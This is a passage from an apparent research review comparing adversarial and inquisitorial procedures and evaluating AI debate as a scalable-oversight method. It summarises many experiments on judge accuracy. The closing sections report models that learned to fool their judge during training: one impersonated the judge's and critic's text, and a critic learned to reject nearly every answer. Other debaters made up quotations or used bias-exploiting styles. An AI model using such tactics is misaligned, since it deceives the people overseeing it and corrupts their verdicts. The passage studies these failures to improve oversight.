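The experimenters chose the partisans at random, and facts cost every student the same, so the opponents were about equally capable. The experiment didn't vary their ability, and the closest it came to a mismatch was pairing a partisan with a neutral opponent. In those pairs, an evenly balanced case reached the judge as 60–40 in the partisan's favour, and a 75–25 case as 88–12. When both sides were partisans, the balanced case stayed balanced. These figures come from only five to ten pairs of each kind. The experimenters put the pairs together afterwards because some students' supposed opponents were not there.

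An opposing advocate may also protect against bias in the judge, as Fuller believed. In a 1972 experiment by the same three researchers, decision makers' existing bias affected their decisions less when two people presented the facts than when one person did.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a judge who sees each side's most favourable evidence with one who sees a neutral sample, and found that neither always does better. Suppose ten witnesses estimate a car's speed. An investigating judge averages all ten estimates. Opposing advocates report only the highest and the lowest, and their judge takes the midpoint. If every error up to 30 mph in either direction is equally likely, the midpoint is typically off by 3.7 mph and the average by 5.5 mph. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same overall spread, the average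 is still typically off by 5.5 mph, but the midpoint is off by 7.5 mph.

For the midpoint to work, the advocates must also be equal. In the first case, if one advocate can reach only three of the ten witnesses, the midpoint shifts by an average of nearly 5 mph in the other's favour.

### Who holds the hidden facts

In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared the two procedures in full. Each dispute had a party who ought to win, "Mr. Right", and one who ought to lose, "Mr. Wrong". A referee decided every dispute. In the inquisitorial version, the referee also ran the investigation, and the parties were only witnesses.

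When only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that discredited him, the inquisitorial procedure brought out more of the truth and led to more accurate decisions, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

A likely reason is that a party with a clue knows what to ask and has more to gain from asking than a referee does. In the injured worker's case, if the worker has heard that the manufacturer skipped its March inspection, she will demand the March records. Without that clue, she will not know what to demand, and a passive judge will not demand it for her.

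This experiment varied the parties' information and not their skill. It suggests that even equally skilled advocates may do worse than an investigator if one of them has no idea what the other is hiding. Two copies of an AI model avoid this problem if they have read the same documents, but they may not if each works from a different company's files.

Shin had made a stronger claim for advocates in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. In his model, the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. This is because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on whichever party probably knows more.

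Suppose that each side is right half the time and that only the side in the right can find proof. The manufacturer finds it 90% of the time when it is right, and the worker 30%. If nobody produces proof, the worker is probably right, because a manufacturer in the right would usually have found some. A judge who decides for the worker whenever both are silent is correct in 95% of all cases. If instead each side finds proof 60% of the time when it is right, silence is not evidence for either side, and her accuracy falls to 80%. A judge who reasons this way therefore does worse when the parties are equally informed. A judge who tosses a coin when nobody has proof is right 80% of the time in both situations.

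Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested this on disputes where the decisive facts never came out. Their decision makers did not reason as Shin's arbitrator does. In the 2004 version of the study, the inquisitorial referees were also more accurate in these disputes, the opposite of Shin's prediction. Adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the stake equally, which is tempting when two people contradict each other with equal confidence. If one of them is entirely right, an equal split gives half the money to the wrong person every time, which is on average no better than tossing a coin for the whole stake.

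### Two experts who both know the answer

*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested advocates who were equally well informed. The 324 participants answered maths questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each question had two possible answers and a one-minute limit, and participants gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, two randomly chosen participants saw the correct answer and acted as experts, telling the rest "a" or "b". One expert earned money when the others answered correctly, and the other earned money when they answered wrongly. Everyone knew this, but only the experts knew which expert was which.

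In theory, the judges should ignore such experts, but they were 37 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when both experts gave it. Agreement was good evidence that an answer was right, because both experts lied about the same question only twice. When the experts did not both give the right answer, the improvement was about 14 points and could have been chance. A debate that assigns the experts opposite answers loses this benefit because they can never agree. The debate that Irving and colleagues first proposed could keep it, since both debaters may choose the same answer.

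Some of the experts could also give reasons and reply to each other, with up to three turns each, and the judges then read the transcript. The expert who gained when judges answered correctly always told the truth and the other always lied, much as in an AI debate with assigned sides. Judges were still 44 points more likely to be right than people working alone.

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) breaks the results down by question difficulty. On questions that most of the control group got right, judges who read the experts' reasons earned an estimated 45 cents out of a possible 50, compared with 29 cents for people working alone. On harder questions, judges who read the reasons earned 12 cents and people working alone earned 2. Judges who heard only "a" or "b" earned 13 cents on the harder questions, so the reasons added nothing there. For judges who answered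 every question, 45 cents would mean 95% accuracy and 12 cents would mean 62%.

Both experts knew the answer whether the question was easy or hard, so equality between them cannot explain the difference between easy and hard questions. That difference depended on how well the judges could follow the argument. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that on hard questions most judges could not follow the reasons, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. Reasons did help the less able judges, who earned 27 cents a question when the experts gave reasons and 7 cents when they did not. The more able judges earned 34 cents with reasons and 19 cents without.

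In other versions, the experimenters punished lies or checked the experts' statements. When a check found a false statement, they replaced it with the correct answer before the judges heard it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Rule for the experts | Expert tells the truth, compared with no extra rule | Judge is right, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
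| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| Checks half the time, no fine | +5 (may be chance) | +23 |
| Checks half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Exchange of reasons, no fine | −11 (may be chance) | +44 |

A $1 fine worked almost as well as a $15 one, even though an expert who fooled all 11 judges in a typical session would earn $5.50. Checks without a fine barely made the experts more honest, and the judges improved largely because of the corrected statements.

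Only someone who already knows the truth, as the experimenters did, can fine every lie. A supervisor of stronger AI systems could fine lies only on questions she can check, so occasional checks combined with fines come closest to her situation. Here the experimenters checked half the time, so the results do not show whether rarer checks would work.

### When a second expert makes jurors doubt both

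Trials often depend on expert witnesses whose research the jurors cannot evaluate. *Expert Evidence*, a research summary by the psychologist Margaret Kovera, describes experiments in which one expert relies on a flawed study. Experts for the other side point out the flaws. Jurors who hear them become more sceptical of expert evidence, but no better at telling sound research from flawed research.

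For example, suppose jurors would believe a sound study 80% of the time and a flawed one 70% of the time. If an opposing expert lowers these figures to 50% and 40%, jurors believe fewer flawed studies but also fewer sound ones, and the gap stays at 10 percentage points. Jurors seem to conclude that experts say what they are paid to say or that scientists disagree about the subject. Cross-examination does not seem to make them more alert to flawed methods either. The summary covers the effect of adding an opposing expert but does not address whether the two experts' relative ability matters.

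Haw (2012), in *Adversarial Economics in Antitrust Litigation*, argues that rival experts can also hide a consensus. Antitrust cases often depend on economists' testimony about how a business practice affects competition. Even if 95 economists in 100 hold one view, each side's lawyers call their own expert, so the court hears one expert for that view and one against, which can make a settled question look deadlocked.

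This problem arises partly because the experts are evenly matched, since a weak expert for the minority view would be less misleading. The partisans in Lind and colleagues' study also made lopsided evidence look more balanced, but they had to find the facts that favoured their side, whereas a party in an antitrust case needs only one economist willing to testify.

### How much of the search to leave to the parties

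A court can combine both procedures. Parisi represents the mixture with a weight, $I$, that runs from 0, where the verdict depends only on what the parties present, to 1, where it depends only on what the judge finds herself. The plaintiff's expected return is

$$I R_I + (1-I)R_A\frac{E_p}{E_p+E_d} - cE_p$$

Here $R_I$ is the award that the judge's own findings support, and $R_A$ is the amount the parties can fight over. $E_p$ and $E_d$ are the plaintiff's and defendant's efforts, and $c$ is the cost of a unit of effort. This is Tullock's contest with a smaller prize, so two equal parties each spend $(1-I)R_A/4$. If they are fighting over $100,000 and $I$ is 0.8, they spend $10,000 in total. Waste increases with the number of claimants. Four equal claimants to the same $100,000 would spend a total of $75,000 in a purely adversarial court, compared with $50,000 for two.

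Parisi assumes that effort by either the parties or the judge makes verdicts more accurate, with diminishing returns, and finds that the best procedure usually combines the two. The judge should do more of the investigating when the parties' searches are expensive, when many parties compete or when she can investigate cheaply. She can leave more to the parties if strict rules of evidence already discourage them from overspending. The model doesn't settle who should do more in prominent cases, because accuracy is worth more there whoever provides it, though Parisi leans toward giving the parties more control.

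The parties in this model are always equally capable. To see how the weight affects the value of equality, suppose that being right triples the effect of an advocate's effort and that $100,000 is at stake, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that the judge's own investigation gives the right answer 65% of the time and decides half the cases, and that the advocates' contest decides the rest.

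| | Accuracy, equal advocates | Accuracy, one side four times as efficient | Total spent by equal advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates decide every case | 75% | 67.6% | $37,500 |
| Judge's investigation decides half | 70% | 66.3% | $18,750 |

The gain from equality falls from about seven percentage points to fewer than four when the judge shares the investigating. Involving her saves the equal parties $18,750 but adds five wrong verdicts per hundred. If we ignore the cost of her investigation, the purely adversarial court is better only when a wrong verdict does more than $375,000 of harm. If her investigation were right 80% of the time, involving her would both save money and improve accuracy.

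*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas in the adversarial procedure people can investigate only as far as their wealth allows. This objection is serious when a poor defendant has to pay for a defence, but weaker in AI debate, where the developer can give both sides enough resources to investigate properly.

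## Whether judges become more accurate as equal AI debaters grow stronger

In most AI debate experiments, copies of one model argue against each other on questions with known answers, so the judge's accuracy reflects the advantage of arguing for the truth. These experiments can test whether accuracy rises when a stronger model plays both sides, as it must if judges are to converge on the truth. Because the debaters are always equal, the experiments cannot show whether equal debaters are better than unequal ones.

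### A story the judge has not read

Khan and colleagues found that judges do become more accurate as equal debaters grow stronger. They used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds with the story had. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the question and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word.

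The table shows how accurate judges were when GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, played the debaters and the consultant. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| Help the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate between equals | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | about 89% or more |

Debate gave the model judge back about three-fifths of the accuracy it lost by not reading the story.

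To vary the debaters' strength, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four models. Some wrote several drafts and submitted the most persuasive, and others revised their drafts after criticism. A tournament gave each debater a rating, and each then debated a copy of itself on new questions. The higher a pair's rating, the more often the judge was right. This happened because, by their ratings, the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. Those that chose among drafts did so by how well each draft persuaded a model that had not read the story, not by its accuracy.

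Two weaker judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, showed the same trend with lower accuracy. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. A stronger speaker therefore helped the judge only when an equally strong speaker argued the other side.

The evidence from human judges is more limited. Khan and colleagues showed them debates by two weaker pairs of debaters, which model judges had rated at 79 and −60 points, compared with 141 for the strongest pair. People were less accurate with both weaker pairs than with the strongest, but about equally accurate with the two weaker pairs despite the 139-point gap. People and models evidently find different things persuasive. The weaker pairs also debated different questions, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

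### What the stronger debaters did better

Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, while weaker ones more often made up quotations, which the software exposed. The model judge was most accurate when Khan and colleagues allowed only quotations, less accurate when they allowed both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when they allowed only arguments. Free argument therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, and the right side's advantage came from the quotations. This is close to Froeb and Kobayashi's coin-flipping contest, where nobody can fake the evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without a way to verify quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

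The mistakes suggest that better debaters could raise accuracy further. Human judges got 12% of debates wrong. In 67% of these cases the correct debater had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent. Both faults should become rarer as models improve. Other causes would remain, since 25% of the mistakes involved a careless judge and 26% involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. (Some mistakes had several causes.)

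Part of the truth advantage may come from models being trained to be honest, rather than from truth being easier to argue. Debaters assigned the wrong answer sometimes conceded. If a debater concedes in one debate in five and the judge guesses at random in the rest, accuracy is 60% even though the judge learns nothing from the arguments. Khan and colleagues used tempting wrong answers partly to discourage concessions, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Training debaters to win might remove their reluctance to lie and so reduce the truth advantage.

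### When the judge can see everything

The gains disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, a GPT-4 judge that read a debate between copies of GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from GPT-4's debates either. Khan and colleagues suspected Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments.

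*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study from Google DeepMind, tested this more widely by having copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine datasets before four judges. In three of the datasets, the answer was in an article that only the debaters could read. Debate made every judge more accurate on these datasets except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when it read the article itself.

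In five other datasets, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself. The ninth dataset included images, and debate made no clear difference there. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

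The researchers then compared five debaters, from Gemma 7B up to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four drafts. All five had a positive truth advantage. When the judge could not see the article, the advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's strength, and accuracy rose too. Neither showed a clear trend when the judge could see everything.

This comparison may be unfair to debate because the debaters wrote only simultaneous opening statements, so neither could expose the other's errors. But replies did not seem to matter in the main experiment, where cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues' model judges were also most accurate after one or two rounds.

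The Google DeepMind data also bear on whether an advocate's choice of side is itself evidence. Asked directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 84% of the questions where the judge saw everything, so a judge who always trusted its answer would be right that often. An equally strong opponent makes the judge doubt the model's answer whether it is right or wrong. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones in a debate than with a consultant defending the same answer. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant.

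Suppose that a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones after consultancy, but accepts 85% and rejects 60% after debate. If the model is right 84% of the time, debate lowers the judge's accuracy from 83% to 81%. But it also halves the share of all cases in which the judge approves a wrong answer, from 12.8% to 6.4%. A developer who rewards a model for every approved answer might accept the lower accuracy, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it.

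### Stronger debaters or a stronger judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* rated 13 models, from a small version of Llama 3.2 to a 2025 version of GPT-4o, separately as judges and as debaters in a debate game. The judge won if it chose the right answer, and otherwise the debaters won. On three datasets (TruthfulQA, a set of logic puzzles, and the stories that Khan and colleagues used), more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed about the same. On a fourth dataset, of yes-or-no questions, neither rating changed much with capability.

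Under this scoring, a flat rating for debaters means that the judge was as accurate with a strong pair as with a weak one. The paper describes this as an expected result of an adversarial contest, and the sceptics predict it too. It is still better than the result for consultancy, where stronger speakers made the judge less accurate.

The result conflicts with the rise that Khan and colleagues found on the same collection of stories, but it is less precise. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions, so the accuracy measured for a single judge with a single pair of debaters could be off by about 20 percentage points. Averaging over many judges reduces this error only partly, because they all answered the same 20 questions. Khan and colleagues used 400 questions for their matched pairs, and they varied the debaters' persuasiveness directly instead of relying on a general measure of ability. Their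 finding is therefore the better guide to these stories, though there is no sign in the other three datasets that it extends further.

All three teams agree that better judges reach better verdicts. This supports debate less than it seems to, because a better judge usually answers more questions correctly even without a debate. A fair test has to compare each judge's accuracy with and without debate.

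### A critic the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. The tree program came from their experiments, in which the same model proposes an answer and criticizes it. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning.

The judges' score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%. The table shows how much adding a critic changed this score compared with consultancy. The last column covers debates only and gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself.

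| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (may be chance) | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (may be chance) | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% |

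With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, so the judge could learn little from it. Those judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after debate, when it tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it.

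Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. A better critic should therefore make the judge more accurate, as long as the judge keeps checking. But the judge will probably also miss any error the critic cannot detect.

The contest between the two sides contributed almost nothing. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the proposed answer and the critic's first statement, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the three pairings that had gained. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so extra computing alone does not explain the gain. The gain came from one independent check by a capable examiner who was free to agree, which supports having a second model more than having an opponent.

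Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The three pairings that gained were the most capable overall, with stronger judges as well as stronger debaters, so the experiment cannot show that stronger debaters would have helped the same judge more.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had no personal stake in the old science fiction stories they were asked about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both citing scientific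 sources.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among judges given consultancy instead, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The paper also reports a 15.2-point difference for mainstream judges, but this is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and consultancy had made them less accurate.

Having an opponent mainly helped judges who were already right to keep their answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Across all consultancies, including those where the consultant argued for the correct answer, 27% to 41% of initially correct judgements became wrong, depending on the judge's initial confidence, compared with 12% to 20% after debates. Debate also made judges' stated confidence more realistic, though only slightly better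 than always answering "50%", which scores 0.25 on a scale where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and their human judges ended up less accurate. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that no supersonic airliner had ever flown. Each person read one debate on a specific question within the topic. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for these people and for six of the model judges, which were not told what to believe.

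| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (may be chance) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (may be chance) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% (may be chance) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (may be chance) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who judged a debate clearly improved, while those who heard a consultant did not. But the debate judges started below 50% accuracy, and the percentages imply that there were only about 92 of them. With so few judges, their true accuracy after debate could be from about 47% to 68%, so they may have ended up little more accurate than chance.

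Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger judge models already had most of the relevant information, so they had little to gain. Gemma 3 4B had less but was apparently too weak to evaluate the arguments, and two equally strong debaters persuaded it to abandon many correct answers. Debate may therefore work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, although human judges also benefited, and their gap was presumably the largest. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

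The researchers also told some model judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may only have been following the instruction to hold a belief, so the results are a poor guide to how real prejudice responds to debate.

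Human judges were 88% accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 57.6% accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The second group heard stronger debaters, so the debaters' skill cannot explain the gap. Khan and colleagues' judges were trained, had passed a selection test and had verified quotations to rely on. Carro and colleagues' judges were members of the public who read three short statements from each side and had no software to verify them. The judge's ability to check the evidence seems to matter more than how well both sides argue.

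### How close to 100%

The evidence therefore supports convergence on the truth for one kind of task, where the judge needs facts from the debaters and can confirm that they are genuine. Even there, a single human judge reached only 88% accuracy, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 346 Elo points. If each new generation of debaters added 100 points to that advantage, accuracy would rise to 93%, then 96%, and would pass 99% with the fifth generation. No experiment has shown that the advantage keeps growing this fast. Khan and colleagues' debaters covered only a short range of ability, and GPT-4-Turbo was no more persuasive when it chose from 32 drafts than when it chose from 16. Their model judge was also wrong 7.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, and better debaters may not be able to correct a judge's misreading.

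When the judge can see the whole problem, the evidence does not yet show a trend to extrapolate to stronger debaters. It fits the third view, that the truth's advantage depends on the judge and the task.

Adding judges has so far brought accuracy closer to 100% than improving the debaters has. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of six people and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 98% on their 47 test questions. That is about what independent mistakes would produce, since a majority of five judges who are each right 88% of the time would be right in nearly 99% of cases. Weighted voting also helped Carro and colleagues' human judges, whose group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it.

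Copies of a model are less useful as a jury. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not reliably more accurate than panels of three, probably because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion among the copies did not help either. A copy that held the right answer against a majority gave it up more often than one that held the wrong answer. On panels that mixed different models and personas, the reverse was true, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%.

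## What happens when one AI debater has an edge

Khan and colleagues rated their 20 debaters in a tournament where none faced a copy of itself, so the results help show how much accuracy a judge loses when one side is stronger. Each of the 40 matches covered 291 questions about the science fiction stories. The two debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers in between, so neither could win just by having the easier answers.

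The published win rates combine debates in which a model had the right answer with those in which it had the wrong one, but they still put an upper limit on how often the weaker debater won when it had the right answer. GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of 32 drafts, won 81.9% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing the best of eight. Even if GPT-4-Turbo won every debate in which it had the right answer, it must have won at least 63.8% of those in which it had the wrong one. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore won at most 36.2% of the debates in which it was right, and the judge's accuracy was at most 68.1%. The table gives the corresponding limits for two other uneven matches.

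| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater wins | Weaker debater wins when right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 77.4% | at most 45.2% | at most 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 drafts | 81.9% | at most 36.2% | at most 68.1% |
| Claude 2.1, revising after criticism | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 86.5% | at most 27.0% | at most 63.5% |

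The same judge was right 76% of the time on other questions from the collection when both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. In the first match, the debaters were the same model, except that one could choose among 16 drafts. That advantage was enough for it to win most of its debates even when it had the wrong answer. Any debater that wins more than three-quarters of its debates overall also wins most of those in which it has the wrong answer.

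To get an estimate rather than a limit, we need the weaker debater's rating when it argues for the correct answer and the stronger debater's rating when it argues for the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues show these ratings only on a graph, but the judge's 76% accuracy with two copies of the same model implies that arguing for the correct answer adds about 196 rating points. If both debaters had that advantage, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate of 81.9% would mean it was about 330 points stronger than GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo would then trail by 134 points when it was right and win 32% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo would win 95% of the time when it was right, so the judge's average accuracy would be 64%, 12 percentage points lower than with equal debaters. The advantage from being right was smaller for weaker debaters, so 32% may be too high. If that advantage averaged 100 points, GPT-3.5-Turbo would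 win only 26% of the time when it was right.

Better judges responded more strongly to the gap in skill between debaters. Khan and colleagues showed the same transcripts to three models. In the last match of the table, Claude 2.1's win rate was 86.5% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 78.7% with another copy of Claude 2.1 and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This may be partly because GPT-4-Turbo also picked the criticisms that guided Claude's revisions. But GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge when the debaters were equally skilled. A judge who notices good arguments rewards both truth and skill, so equal skill may matter more as judges improve.

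### When a model believes one side

Two copies of a model share the same opinions, so the copy that has to argue against them may be at a disadvantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions without agreed answers, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models 300 questions, five times each and then in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

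An advantage from believing one's own side helps the judge only if the beliefs are usually right. Suppose this advantage is 100 Elo points and arguing for the truth gives no advantage of its own, so the side the model believes wins 64% of the time. If the model's beliefs are right in 84% of cases, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were in the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the model holds a common misconception and its beliefs are right in only 30% of cases, the judge's accuracy falls to 44%. A larger advantage from belief only brings the judge closer to the model's own accuracy, which she could get by asking the model directly.

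When researchers use questions with known answers, capable debaters usually believe the correct answer. Debaters arguing for the truth in those experiments may therefore have an advantage partly because they believe what they are arguing, and that part of the advantage would disappear or reverse on questions that the debaters get wrong.

The judge's opinions may also explain part of the result. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a given question in 84.5% of trials, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shares the debaters' opinions, debaters will win more often when they defend what they believe, even if they argue no better for it. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without knowing what the writers believed. It preferred arguments that models had written against their own beliefs and rated them clearer and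 more relevant. The researchers suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more elaborate argument. The arguments GPT-5 found less impressive could still have won debates if the judge already agreed with them.

Letting the debaters choose sides would not necessarily help. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character suggested the opposite view to the models' own, the models often chose to argue that view instead of theirs. If two equal debaters both did this, they would just confirm the judge's prejudice.

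Speaking order can also give one of two equal debaters an edge. When the debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word.

### A change of style on one side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether the way a debater argues can sway people regardless of who is right. They had language models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later speeches in a style meant to exploit a known bias in human judgement and left the other side's unchanged. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

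The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. If the chances were otherwise even, the altered side would win 58.6% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 60 Elo points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

A live opponent might have reduced this effect by pointing out what had changed, but the other side's replies answered the original speeches. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges toward the altered side and none away from it. On the other hand, a model trained against human judges for thousands of rounds might find a more effective style than the researchers did.

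The truth had less influence than style in these debates. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall. That corresponds to a truth advantage of only about 14 Elo points. The apparent benefit of speaking first is harder to interpret. The order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier.

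How much a style edge reduces accuracy depends on which side has it. With a truth advantage of 196 points, giving a 60-point edge to one side at random lowers accuracy only from 75.6% to 75.0%. Always giving it to the wrong side lowers accuracy to 68.7%. Training could produce the second pattern if debaters with good evidence presented it and debaters without any relied on style.

About 30% of participants who saw an altered debate could identify the altered side afterwards. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for participants who couldn't identify it. Noticing the style may have made them less likely to choose that side, but they answered this question after giving their verdicts, so some may have named the side they had rejected. Among participants who explained their reasoning, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46%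 for the rest. Khan and colleagues' judges also did best when they could rely on quotations.

### One model trained in both roles

Liu and colleagues told their models how to argue, but Kenton and colleagues let a model learn whatever won a judge's approval. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticizes it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Training in either role updated the same weights, while the judge stayed the same.

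The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same judge but no critic. They also trained it with rewards for true answers, which shows roughly how well it could have done with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the solutions on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
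| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap to training on true answers, but the gain was only two percentage points. More importantly, without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text written to look as if it came from the judge or the critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

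With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who lacks the right answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so she cannot stop training at that point. A method that keeps its gains is therefore worth more to her than the two-point difference suggests.

One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end he rarely conceded. He looked for skipped steps and quibbled over the wording of problems. When his instructions told him to attack every solution, training led to the same behaviour. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment was free to agree and had no such reward, so it may not stay useful under this kind of training.

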